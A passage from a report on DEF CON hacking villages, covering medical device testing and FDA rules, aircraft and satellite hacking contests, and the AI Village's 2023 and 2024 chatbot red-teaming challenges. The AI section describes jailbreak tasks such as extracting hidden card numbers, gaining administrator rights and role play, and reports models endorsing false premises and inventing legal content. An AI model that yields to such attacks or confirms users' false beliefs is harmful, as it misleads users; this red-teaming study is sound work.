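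The FDA's current guidance on meeting the duty is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which the agency issued on 3 February to replace a version from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA made the revision under a procedure for minor changes and technical clarifications, mainly to match its new quality management rules. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, the FDA recommends that the plan include a published security contact, a process for receiving reports, repair times based on severity, and a way to verify that a patch is genuine. The guidance is not binding, so a company may meet the duty in another way, but the law requires the plan.

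### How much the village influenced the rules

The FDA recommended coordinated disclosure in its 2016 guidance on devices already on the market. The first device village opened the following year, so it can't have been the source of the idea. FDLI's *Medical Device Cyber Security* (2019) reports that some people at first found the recommendations controversial because they asked manufacturers, hospitals and hackers to share information about flaws. A House committee later held up the advice as a model, according to Citeline's *US Lawmakers Praise FDA Tips On Coordinated Vulnerability Programs For Device Cybersecurity*.

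People from the village helped with the next round of guidance. The FDA held a workshop in January 2019, partly to inform the final version of its draft guidance. The programme, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2019), lists Corman and Beau Woods of I Am The Cavalry as panellists. Woods, who organised that summer's device lab, also moderated a session on coordinated disclosure, where the speakers included Nina Alli, the Biohacking Village's project manager. The questions for the panel listed the village as one way of finding flaws.

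*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) makes a larger claim for I Am The Cavalry. The first principle of the group's oath is that manufacturers should design for safety against attack from the start, and the paper says the FDA incorporated this principle into its 2018 safety plan and its draft guidance, including a proposed bill of materials. Woods and colleagues had an interest in saying so. Gottlieb instead said the idea for the bill of materials came from the FDA's work with hospitals, particularly after the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, when many hospitals could not tell which vulnerable products they had. Both accounts may be partly right, since the FDA could have heard the same suggestion from hackers and hospitals.

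This evidence suggests that the village mostly operated alongside the rules instead of shaping them. It gave FDA staff regular contact with researchers and showed hesitant companies that they could survive a public test, which probably made the rules easier to introduce. No public record seems to link section 524B to anything found in the lab. The FDA's influence on the village is much clearer, because most of the 40 devices in the lab in 2019 arrived after the agency asked for them.

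The practice has spread. I Am The Cavalry's *Disclosure Programs* lists about 20 medical device and health technology companies that accept reports from outsiders, including Philips, Abbott, Siemens and Medtronic.

### Manufacturers choose the devices

A company that chooses which products to exhibit can leave out its least secure ones. In 2024 Medtronic brought two products that it did not yet sell in the United States, a surgical robot called Hugo and a new insulin delivery system. Medtronic's *When health tech meets ethical hacking* (2024) describes a year of building, dismantling and testing before the event. Vince Nguyen, one of its engineering managers, said the likelihood of hackers finding anything was low "because we did our due diligence". The hackers found no vulnerabilities, for the third year in a row according to Medtronic.

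A clean result after that much preparation is weak evidence that the pumps and pacemakers patients already have are secure. It is also good publicity, as one of the company's engineers acknowledged.

But if the prospect of DEF CON makes a company spend a year looking for flaws, patients benefit even if the hackers find none. Flaws are also cheapest to fix before a product goes on sale. Still, companies can't foresee every flaw. The same Medtronic article reports that hackers found 42 unique vulnerabilities that year in the products of the ten companies that attended, and the CareLink flaws followed in 2025.

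Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the 42, so it is impossible to tell whether they were trivial or dangerous. The number is therefore weak evidence of the lab's value, though it shows that choosing the exhibits didn't guarantee that none would be found.

The lab best counters the selectiveness of its exhibits by letting visitors bring their own equipment. This still leaves out most large hospital machines, which few people can buy second-hand and bring to the conference. The Voting Village had the opposite bias, towards old equipment, and testing both old and new equipment would be better than testing only one kind.

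### Waiting to publish

Because each manufacturer's policy governs publication, a slow company can keep a flaw secret while patients go on using the device. I Am The Cavalry responded to this concern in its announcement of the 2017 village, saying that people should handle flaws in safety equipment "with both due haste and due care". A quick repair protects patients, but engineers also have to check that it does no harm, since a faulty patch on a defibrillator could be fatal. The group added that researchers may be more reluctant to publish a flaw that nobody has fixed or can fix.

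This is a good argument for giving manufacturers time, but a weaker one for giving them unlimited time. The agencies whose volunteers help at the lab can press a slow company to act, as the FDA did in the pacemaker dispute, but patients have no way of knowing whether they have.

Rival companies may learn about flaws much sooner than the public. Nguyen said in September 2024, the month after the conference, that his team had been discussing what hackers found in competitors' devices so that it could improve its own designs. A flaw in one company's pump may therefore help make another company's pump safer, but competitors could be discussing flaws while the public knew only that there were 42 of them. The organisers could reduce this gap by publishing each year how many flaws researchers reported, how serious they were and how many the manufacturers had fixed.

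### Telling patients

Patients have more to lose from a frightening headline than voters do. Someone who reads that hackers can take over pacemakers might refuse one, even though for most people the illness is far more dangerous than an attacker. Others might stop using a home monitor that would have warned a doctor about a failing heart.

The FDA responded by bringing patients into the discussion. It invited people with implanted devices, some of them security researchers, to the 2019 village. Schwartz told Marks that patients didn't need to become experts, but needed to understand enough to weigh a device's benefits against its risks. Radcliffe, who by then worked for the medical and laboratory equipment maker Thermo Fisher Scientific, spoke on a patient panel at the January workshop. In September that year, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss how to tell patients about security flaws,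 and the FDA later published a paper of recommended practices.

Conversations at the 2019 village also led a group of doctors and researchers to propose "cybersecurity informed consent", which they presented in a later Biohacking Village talk. Informed consent normally means that a doctor explains the risks of a treatment before the patient agrees to it, and the group wanted doctors to explain the risk of hacking too. Patients who hear about that risk calmly beforehand may be less shocked by a later news story, but explaining it would take time in appointments that are already short.

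Medtronic's notice about CareLink is a decent example of how to tell patients about security flaws. The company told patients and doctors to keep using the system as intended, said it had seen no attacks or harm, and gave a phone number for questions. It could reassure them because the flaws were already fixed. A notice about a flaw in an implant that nobody can update would be much harder to write, and patients would need a doctor's advice more than a phone number.

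## The Aerospace Village and the satellite contests

The Aerospace Village opened in 2019 as the Aviation Village. Manufacturers can't bring an airliner or an orbiting satellite to Las Vegas as they can an insulin pump, so the village has relied mostly on spare parts, simulators and tests that ordinary visitors couldn't join.

### Why aircraft and satellites are hard to bring

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. A Boeing 787 costs $250 million, according to Greenberg's *A Boeing Code Leak Exposes Security Flaws Deep in a 787's Guts*, and recent parts are very expensive even second-hand. Ken Munro of the security company Pen Test Partners, who has supported the village since its first year, explains in *DEFCON 34* (2026) that independent researchers mostly get access to retired aircraft, whose technology is at least 20 years old. Many aircraft of that age still fly, so the research is useful,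 but it reveals little about newer designs.

Safety certification is another obstacle. An airline can't let strangers take a jet apart and then return it to service right away, because mechanics would first have to show that it was still in its approved condition. Software fixes are slow for similar reasons. In Dark Reading's *Aviation Faces Increasing Cybersecurity Scrutiny*, Boeing said that aviation has no "quick" way to patch software because development has to follow specific regulations.

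Operators can't bring satellites back for repair. James Pavur, who wrote his doctoral thesis on securing satellites, told Hardcastle (2023), in *Uncle Sam wants DEF CON hackers to pwn this Moonlighter satellite*, that operators have very little tolerance for losing contact because nobody can go up and reboot the machine. They build in several ways to reach a failed satellite, and each gives an attacker another way in.

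Military equipment is often secret as well. US export rules treat showing controlled technical data to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. These rules cover many satellite parts as well as fighter jets. DEF CON's visitors can stay anonymous, so organisers cannot know who is looking at the equipment.

### The first Aviation Village

Dark Tangent (2019) announced the village in *Aviation Village at DEF CON 27*, blaming "fractured trust on both sides" for the lack of cooperation between hackers and the aviation industry. Beau Woods, who also organised that summer's medical device lab, posted the plans in a forum thread by gurneyh (2019), *Aviation Village Updates*. The village would have about 3,000 square feet, and Department of Homeland Security staff would help assess any flaws and coordinate the response.

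The US Air Force helped set up the village. An organiser told Thomson (2019), in *US military swoops into DEF CON seeking a few good hackers*, that building it and getting the security clearances had taken "eight months of pain". Engineers from a naval air station brought Lego helicopters and cargo planes connected to small circuit boards that ran control systems for avionics (aircraft electronics). Anyone could plug in a laptop and try to hack them. The village also had an F-35 fighter simulator and a Lego air base, which was included because the military was worried about the old systems that control its bases' power supplies.

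The real equipment on open display came mostly from eBay and scrapyards. Pen Test Partners had filled a long table with cockpit displays, entertainment units and other parts, most of them retired. Airbus and Boeing had no visible presence, although Boeing told Dark Reading that it was involved behind the scenes. Norwegian Air was the only commercial airline that visibly took part. The organisers had dropped the word "Hacking" from the village's name to please industry officials worried about public perception.

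Patrick Kiley of Rapid7 demonstrated his research on small private aircraft, which can use the same kind of CAN bus as cars. He had already reported the weaknesses to the companies whose equipment he hacked. They thanked him but didn't say what they would change, and he didn't know whether they had fixed anything.

A Lego helicopter is a good way to teach someone how avionics communicate, but it can't show whether a real helicopter is secure. The Air Force tested that with a much smaller group of people in a hotel suite upstairs.

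### The F-15 test

The Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of technology specialists on short postings, had been widening hackers' access in stages since 2016. Its first contests were open to almost anyone but covered only public targets such as military websites. It then let smaller groups of vetted hackers test more sensitive systems under non-disclosure agreements. Marks (2019) reports in *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet* that the service had run about a dozen of these restricted tests by August 2019.

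The Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, or TADS, collects data from an F-15's cameras and sensors in flight. Hackers tested it in November 2018 without touching the device, and Thomson reports that they found 22 software vulnerabilities.

For the second round, Synack brought seven of the hackers to a suite in the Cosmopolitan hotel during DEF CON. No outside researchers had been allowed physical access to the system before. Over two days, the hackers attacked it with malicious software, pliers and screwdrivers, and took apart five units worth about $20,000 each.

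The hackers found many more vulnerabilities, though neither Marks nor Thomson gives a number for this round. They also got back in through flaws that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix since November. Will Roper, who was in charge of buying the Air Force's equipment, had expected the results to be about this bad and blamed decades of neglect. RallyPoint's *How hackers breached an Air Force system* quotes him as saying that the hackers got in through ports and functions that should have been disabled, and which the industry didn't know were in its supply chain.

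Marks calls TADS a vital flight system, which makes the result sound more alarming than it was. The hackers could have shut down equipment that gathers video and sensor data. That could ruin a mission, but nothing in his article suggests they could have affected how the aircraft flew.

The failed repairs are the best argument for how the Air Force ran this test. A single round would have produced a list of flaws and perhaps a report that someone had fixed them, but the second round showed that some of the fixes didn't work. Roper, who had the authority to order changes, also heard the results in person on Saturday afternoon from the people who had done the work. The public has no way to find out whether the next repairs were any better.

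The Air Force didn't always have the right to test the aircraft it owned. Roper told Marks that some contractors owned the software in the systems they had built and wouldn't let the Air Force give outsiders access to it. County election offices had a similar problem with their voting machines.

For 2020, Roper wanted vetted hackers to attack every digital system on a military plane at an air base near Las Vegas. He also wanted them to test the ground controls of a working satellite. DEF CON moved online that year, but the Air Force still held a satellite contest.

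### From ground hardware to orbit

The contest, Hack-A-Sat, began in August 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory announced it in AFRL's *U.S. Defense, Air Force Departments invite hackers to re-imagine how space systems* (2020) as part of a programme run with the Defense Digital Service. AFRL's *Hack-A-Sat 4* (2023) describes how the organisers moved towards a real target over four years:

| Year | What the finalists worked on |
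|---|---|
| 2020 | Flatsats, which are satellite electronics laid out on the ground, plus one indirect challenge in orbit |
| 2021 | Flatsats with digital twins (software copies of a satellite), which teams attacked and defended |
| 2022 | A digital twin of Moonlighter, a satellite then under construction |
| 2023 | Moonlighter itself, in orbit |

The Aerospace Corporation built the Moonlighter satellite to be hacked in the last stage. Aaron Myrick, the project leader there, told Hardcastle that his team had to design one for the purpose because hacking a live spacecraft puts its mission at risk.

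Teams qualified online on 1 and 2 April 2023. AFRL's *Hack-A-Sat competition highlights on-orbit hacking* explains that they earned points for speed and accuracy and that the top five went to Las Vegas. Pavur, who competed but didn't reach the final, recalled very hard problems about where objects in space would be and where they were going. The finalists had beaten more than 700 other teams, according to IT Brew's *Hackers compete to break into the Space Force’s Moonlighter satellite* (2023). Several were alliances of smaller teams, because few groups had enough people who understood orbits, radio and software.

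Moonlighter weighed about 5 kg. A SpaceX rocket took it to the International Space Station in June 2023, and it went into its own orbit in early July. The organisers protected it in several ways:

- It had no propulsion, which AFRL's *Hack-A-Sat’s Moonlighter satellite deploys to low Earth orbit* lists as a safety feature. Nobody could burn its fuel or drive it into another orbit.
- The hackers' target was a separate computer that behaved like a flight computer. A firewall isolated it from the satellite's other systems, as Dark Reading's *Moonlighter Satellite Offers In-Orbit Target for Space Hackers* explains.
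- The organisers operated the satellite themselves. Kratos (2023), a company that works on satellite systems, reports that teams had to submit their commands for review well before each transmission.

Ground stations could reach Moonlighter only during certain passes, so the teams had few chances to send commands. Captain Kevin Bernert of the Space Force said the organisers didn't know when those passes would be until a week before the contest. Each team submitted its commands, waited for the satellite to come within range, and found out afterwards whether the commands had worked.

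CyberScoop's *How a hacking crew overtook a satellite* describes some of the tasks. In one, teams had to get into the camera and take a photograph from space. In another, called "Christmas in August", they had to make the satellite fly close to the North Pole. The satellite had no engine, so they had to trick its GPS receiver. Only one team, mHACKeroni, solved a cryptography task called Iron Bank.

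A suspicious package forced everyone out of the building on Saturday night, and the organisers moved first to a stairwell and then to a hotel room to collect the last data from the satellite. The Italian team mHACKeroni, which had 60 members, won the $50,000 first prize. Poland Can Into Space, the 2022 winner, came second and received $30,000, and jmp fs:[rcx] came third and received $20,000.

### What the contest tested

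*Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) reports that several teams hacked into a real satellite in the final. The organisers had built the satellite to be hacked and loaded it with puzzles, so the result doesn't show how easily someone could take over a working communications or weather satellite.

The final was less ambitious than the organisers had hoped. The year before, each of seven teams had operated and defended its own simulated satellite while attacking the others. This time five teams shared one real satellite, and none had full control of it. The simulation was in some ways more realistic, because teams could make mistakes that would have destroyed real hardware.

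One finalist, Johannes Willbold, a doctoral student at Ruhr University Bochum and a member of the team Krautsat, provided stronger evidence about real satellites. He and other German researchers had analysed the software of three. He told CyberScoop, in *Hackers prepare to take on a satellite at DEF CON*, that many lacked basic protection, including ways to block commands from outsiders. None of the researchers had a background in space security. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* records that the European Space Agency also oversaw a demonstration hack of an operational satellite in 2023.

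An attacker may be able to start with systems on the ground instead of the satellite. When Russia attacked Viasat's satellite internet service at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the intruders first broke into the company's ground systems. They then used the satellite network to spread the attack, which cut off tens of thousands of users across Europe.

The contest's main benefit was probably bringing together people who had never worked on the same problem. Rachel Mann, a programme manager at the Air Force laboratory, said that one company had created a new division to combine its cyber and space staff. The laboratory credits the first three contests with reaching more than 5,000 researchers and informing the design of more secure space systems, but its summary gives no example of a design that changed.

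Bernert expected Moonlighter to burn up in the atmosphere about a year and a half after the final. Companies have since taken up the idea, and Deloitte invested $10 million to develop and launch its own cyber training satellite, Deloitte-1. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Satellite Will Help Cyber Defenders Train to Stop Hackers in Orbit* reports that Deloitte-1 also earns money by collecting radio data, so trainees practice on a working commercial satellite.

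### Boeing and the 787

In the week of the first Aviation Village, Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, gave a talk at Black Hat about an attack on the Boeing 787. In September 2018, he had used a Google search to find an unprotected Boeing server that held part of the 787's software. He worked out the attack by studying that code and had never tested it on an aircraft.

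The 787 has one network for flight systems and a less trusted one for equipment such as passenger entertainment and satellite links. The two are not physically separate. A cabinet of computers between them decides what may pass, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed special conditions on the design in 2008 because of the risk. In IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (2019), Santamarta sets out an attack that would go roughly like this:

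1. Take over a device on the less trusted network, such as the entertainment system.
2. Find a firewall rule that lets traffic from that device reach a maintenance computer in the cabinet.
3. Exploit a memory flaw in the maintenance computer, whose software Honeywell wrote, to run the attacker's own code there.
4. Use that computer's normal connections to the flight network to send maintenance commands or new software to units such as the brake or engine controllers.

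The last step would fail if those units properly checked who had made the software. IOActive said it didn't know whether they did.

Boeing and Honeywell replied promptly and held weekly talks with IOActive. In July 2019, they confirmed that the flaws were in the code. But Boeing said it couldn't exploit them in a laboratory or on a production 787 because other protections blocked the attack. In a statement printed in ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says* (2019), Boeing accused IOActive of using "rudimentary tools" and ignoring Boeing's results. The FAA said it was satisfied with the assessment of the issue and would not disclose details of the protections.

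Boeing wouldn't tell IOActive what the protections were, how it had tested them or which version of the software it had used. The version mattered because Santamarta's copy dated from early 2016, and Boeing might have fixed or protected the code since. IOActive offered to help reproduce the flaws in Boeing's laboratory, but Boeing declined.

Santamarta could prove that the flaws existed because he had the code, but he needed a 787 or a laboratory copy of its networks to find out whether an attacker could use them to reach the brakes. Boeing had both, so its evidence on that question was better than his, but nobody outside could check it. The FAA's support is also evidence, though perhaps weaker than it seems. *The guy with rudimentary tools who hyped things* (Santamarta, 2022) quotes a study in which FAA officials said inspectors relied on the applicant to identify and explain cybersecurity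 issues. That passage concerns certification in general, and the FAA may have looked more closely at this dispute.

Other researchers who reviewed the findings told Greenberg that a full attack on an aircraft's most sensitive systems was far from a material threat, but they still thought the flaws showed a troubling lack of attention to security. Their assessment seems fair. Boeing could have settled much of the remaining dispute by letting an independent laboratory try the attack and publish whether it worked, without revealing how the defences operate.

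Santamarta signed a non-disclosure agreement so that he could discuss the technical details with Boeing, but he writes that no technical discussions followed. The agreement left him less free to defend his work in public, while Boeing could still criticise it.

Access to an aircraft wouldn't have settled the argument for outsiders unless they could also see the results. In 2016, a team led by the Department of Homeland Security remotely hacked an older Boeing 757 parked at an airport in New Jersey, within 48 hours of getting access to it. Boeing firmly denied that the test had identified any vulnerability. The details were still classified when IOActive published its paper three years later, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

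### The village from 2020 to 2026

Boeing changed its approach fairly quickly. It took part in DEF CON in August 2020 and said it was ready to "embrace" hackers, according to Dark Reading's *Boeing's DEF CON Debut a Sign of the Times* (2020). Santamarta acknowledged that this was a good result of the dispute, though he never heard from the company again. Boeing now has a disclosure policy that promises not to take legal action over accidental, good-faith violations and offers recognition but no money. In 2023, Boeing joined Pen Test Partners and United Airlines on a panel about working with researchers, according to RSA Conference's *Joining Forces with the White Hat Researchers* (2023).

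Relations elsewhere didn't improve as much. Santamarta found flaws in a certified cockpit system made by Collins and began discussing them with the company in 2021. He says its staff were pleasant but avoided technical discussion and worked to prevent a test in a controlled environment. He published the research in 2022 and said he planned no more work on aviation. At DEF CON in 2025, Matt Gaffney gave a talk about the industry's handling of vulnerability reports called *VDP in Aviation How it shouldn't be done!*

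The village's organisers had by then renamed it the Aerospace Village because aviation increasingly depends on satellites, according to Aerospace America. It returned to DEF CON in August 2026. Its website lists Boeing, United Airlines, Viasat and the Aerospace Corporation among its sponsors.

Most government support has come from the military. The Air Force helped found the village and brought its own equipment, and it later ran Hack-A-Sat with the Space Force. The Department of Homeland Security offered to coordinate the response to any flaws. The FAA, which certifies airliners, doesn't seem to have publicly asked manufacturers to bring their products, as the Food and Drug Administration did for medical devices in 2019. Such a request might persuade more companies to take part, though they would still need equipment they could spare.

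In 2026, visitors could try landing an Airbus in Pen Test Partners' flight simulator. Munro and a colleague also presented flaws in electronic conspicuity devices, which are small, fairly cheap sensors that warn light-aircraft pilots about other planes nearby. In some cases, an attacker could delete a warning or make the device give wrong advice that put two aircraft on conflicting paths. Two weeks later, the company had not published a full account because it kept finding more flaws.

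Researchers can buy those sensors, but an airliner's network is much harder to get hold of. Two of Munro's colleagues gave an introductory talk on AFDX, the type of network that connects flight systems on the 787 and several Airbus models. They could study it only because someone gave them access to a test bench, which Munro called "a fortuitous stroke of luck".

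## Public testing of AI models at DEF CON

The AI Village based its first public test of chatbots partly on the Biohacking Village's medical device lab. The mathematician Sven Cattell founded the AI Village for people interested in the security of machine learning, software that learns patterns from data. In 2023 and 2024, it invited anyone at DEF CON to look for faults in large language models, the systems that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. This is a form of AI red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes the US executive order on AI, which defined the term as "a structured testing effort to find flaws".

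### Persuading the companies

The idea came from the 2022 conference, where Cattell set up an image generator and showed visitors how to break it. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* records that Beau Woods, who had built the medical device lab, gave the organisers all his notes and helped throughout. The organisers soon switched from images to text, because disturbing images affect people more than disturbing text and DEF CON has many teenage visitors.

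A few companies were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People then began posting its harmful answers online without telling OpenAI first, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff saw the AI Village as another way of doing the same thing. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel.

Austin Carson founded SeedAI, a group that wants more Americans to have access to AI. He revived the plan with a successful trial at the South by Southwest festival in March. The White House science office liked the event because it fitted the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. With White House support, the organisers got the companies to sign up, much as the Food and Drug Administration had brought manufacturers to the device lab.

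The companies agreed on two conditions. The organisers would hide which company had made each model and would not disclose the findings until six months after the conference. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* quotes Cattell as saying the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

### The 2023 challenge

Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give a slightly lower total of 164,208 messages, in 17,469 conversations with 2,244 people over two and a half days.

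According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks. The tasks covered factual errors, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. In one, the model played a systems administrator, and the contestant had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. The most popular task, with 2,350 conversations, was to extract a hidden credit card number. The least popular, with 191, was "overcorrection", which meant showing that a model treated similar questions inconsistently because it overcompensated for bias against a minority group.

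When contestants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation, and human graders decided whether to award points. Some tasks were difficult to grade. One contestant had to make a model say that some people were less valuable than others, and got it to say that doctors had more value than other professions. CyberScoop reported that the judges disagreed about whether this counted. Rumman Chowdhury, an organiser who also judged, thought it did, while others thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society. At a trial at Howard University that July, organisers had already found that more than one person needed to decide final grades, partly because some answers required cultural knowledge that a grader lacked.

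On Friday morning, a fault in the village's platform used up people's registration codes before creating their accounts. Scale's fix caused a security problem by putting email addresses and passwords into web addresses, which the event's security logs recorded. The organisers and Scale later removed the passwords from their logs.

### How often the models failed

The graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or 42%, although the organisers' slides give 45.39%. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gives the accepted submissions as 15.5% of conversations.

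The lower percentage is a share of all conversations, including those that contestants abandoned, while the higher one is the share of claimed successes that graders agreed with. Neither shows how often a chatbot would fail an ordinary user, because the contestants were trying to make it fail.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates for several tasks, again as a share of submissions:

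| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect maths | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented places | 1,069 | 61% |
| Hidden credit card number | 2,350 | more than half |
| Administrator rights | 1,378 | more than half |
| False statements about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection | 191 | 40% |
| Calling a group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

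ITPro Today concluded that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into factual errors. This is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone can check a sum, so contestants rarely submitted a correct one as an error. Whether a model has excused forced labour is a matter of judgement, so the low rate may partly reflect overoptimistic contestants or strict graders.

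The models were also too different for an average to mean much. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces parts of the organisers' final report, which says some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. The published data don't show which company's model gave which answer, so a customer couldn't use the results to choose between the models.

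Contestants did well by asking questions that contained a false claim, which the model often accepted and elaborated on. Telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times. The final report lists role play among the most successful strategies, while ITPro Today reported that the models largely resisted it. Axios' figures may explain the difference, since contestants tried one common form of role play 2,413 times and succeeded 9.8% of the time, a low rate that still amounts to more than 200 successes.

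Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. Someone who is sincerely mistaken can ask the same kind of question that worked for the hackers.

### What the companies learned

The organisers published their report on 3 April 2024, nearly eight months after the event. They had agreed to wait six months, and CyberScoop had expected the report in February. The Voting Village took about two months to publish its first report and named every manufacturer.

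The companies had good reasons to take part in the challenge. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company can't do red teaming on this scale internally and needs people from different backgrounds. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* said the company hoped to learn from the DEF CON community about NeMo Guardrails, its software for keeping chatbots on topic. None of the companies seems to have published a list of changes it made because of the challenge, though any of them may have made repairs privately.

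In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the organisers later wrote that the 2023 contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" or to insights into improving the models. They also acknowledged that companies struggled to use the findings at scale because of their formats.

The contest succeeded as public education. It let 2,244 people, including 220 students whom SeedAI flew in from 18 states, test leading models without breaking the companies' terms of service. It also gave researchers a large set of conversations to study. It was much worse at getting flaws fixed than the medical device lab that inspired it, where a hacker could show a flaw directly to the manufacturer's engineer.

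### Why one bad answer is weak evidence

A single demonstration that a ballot scanner installs an unsigned update proves the flaw, because the scanner will do it again. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

Suppose a model gives a bad answer in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The probability that 50 attempts all go well is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a person who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

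Suppose a second model fails in only 0.2% of attempts. One person making 50 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, but ten people making 500 attempts between them have about a 63% chance. If a news story then quotes one embarrassing answer from each model, readers can't tell that the first fails ten times as often. A crowd as large as the one in 2023 can make almost any model look bad. At one attempt per conversation, even the better model would have produced about 35 bad answers.

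A better test counts the good answers too. Suppose a company claims that its model answers a certain kind of question wrongly no more than 1% of the time. A tester chooses 200 such questions in advance and records every result. If the claim is true, the tester should see about two errors or fewer. Ten or more would occur by chance in less than one in 20,000 tests, so ten errors would be strong evidence against the claim. The questions also have to be a fair sample. Testing only questions that the model has already answered wrongly would not show how often it makes errors in general.

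Rare failures can still be important. A model that fails on 2% of questions gives 20,000 bad answers per million, and some answers are dangerous enough that even one is unacceptable. A trick that works every time is more serious than a chance mistake because people can share it. One bad answer is therefore a good reason to investigate how often the failure happens and under what conditions.

### Flaw reports in 2024

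AI Village ran a second challenge in August 2024. It told participants that the first contest had collected single examples of bad behaviour, and that it now wanted "real model evaluations". The new challenge used OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. A separate model, WildGuard, screened OLMo's conversations for harmful requests and answers.

The organisers wrote a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They counted as a flaw any unexpected behaviour that fell outside the model's stated purpose and scope. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, describe how the 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports. The process went roughly like this:

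1. The participant read the model card and picked a claim to challenge.
2. The participant sent prompts to the model, usually through a website built by the security company Dreadnode. The system recorded every prompt and answer.
3. The participant wrote a report arguing that the results contradicted the model card.
4. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, played the part of the vendor. It asked whether the flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it really contradicted the card.
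5. The panel sent the report back with comments, or accepted it, paid a bounty and considered changing the model card.

The complete record in the second step was a big improvement on 2023. Participants couldn't make a model look worse by submitting only its failures, because the panel could look up the rest. Spot checks found several participant arguments that didn't match the data. Dreadnode's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* makes the raw data public, so outsiders can check it too.

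The panel returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure. This frustrated people used to security work, where one working exploit is enough. During the first day, the panel therefore introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single examples and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants. The panel stopped paying $50 for them that evening.

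One security engineer began with single jailbreaks and was unhappy with both the original rule and the change. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to show that a failure was systematic. He earned $2,350 in all, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* is by the winner of the prize for the best single submission, who gave the panel success statistics for each prompt.

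McGregor and colleagues put the total paid at $7,400 from a pool of $10,000. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a report for policymakers from the conference and the University of Chicago, gives the total as $7,850, shared among 48 people. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### What changed after the reports

The 2024 challenge has a public record of changes, unlike the one in 2023. A participant with a background in policy research noticed that the model card could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with invented content. The panel then changed the card to rule out that use.

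McGregor and colleagues believe this change substantially reduces the likelihood of harm among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because the model still gave legal advice afterward and a lawyer in a hurry is unlikely to read a model card. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in a document that participants didn't see, so part of the finding was a mismatch between two documents.

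While reading reports, the panel found that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of issuing a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. Many of the reports therefore partly reflected the event's setup, and a company that used the same two models with a stricter connection might get different results.

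Whether a report shows a flaw also depends on what the vendor has promised. The organisers deliberately made the model card's claims too ambitious to be true, so participants had plenty to disprove. A company that wanted fewer reported flaws could promise less, or write so vaguely that nobody could prove a contradiction. A vendor can set a model's limits by ruling out uses as people find them unsafe, as the panel did with legal advice, or by listing the uses it supports and treating all others as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think the best solution is probably a combination. A list of supported uses would help only if companies accept that a short list makes a general-purpose product harder to sell.

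The panel also had to judge whether chemical formulas were dangerous and whether answers would be offensive or illegal in other cultures. It had legal experts nearby and a fairly uniform group of hackers. A company with millions of customers would need a much wider range of experts. McGregor and colleagues recommend that a vendor consider prohibiting any use for which it can't assess complaints.

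*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), an assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the second challenge "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. The second challenge involved fewer than a quarter as many people, but it was an improvement because it led to documented changes and produced a method that others could copy.

### Criticism from inside DEF CON

DEF CON Franklin published the first *Hackers' Almanack* in 2025 and called its opening chapter "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The chapter includes an essay by Cattell, who had helped run both challenges.

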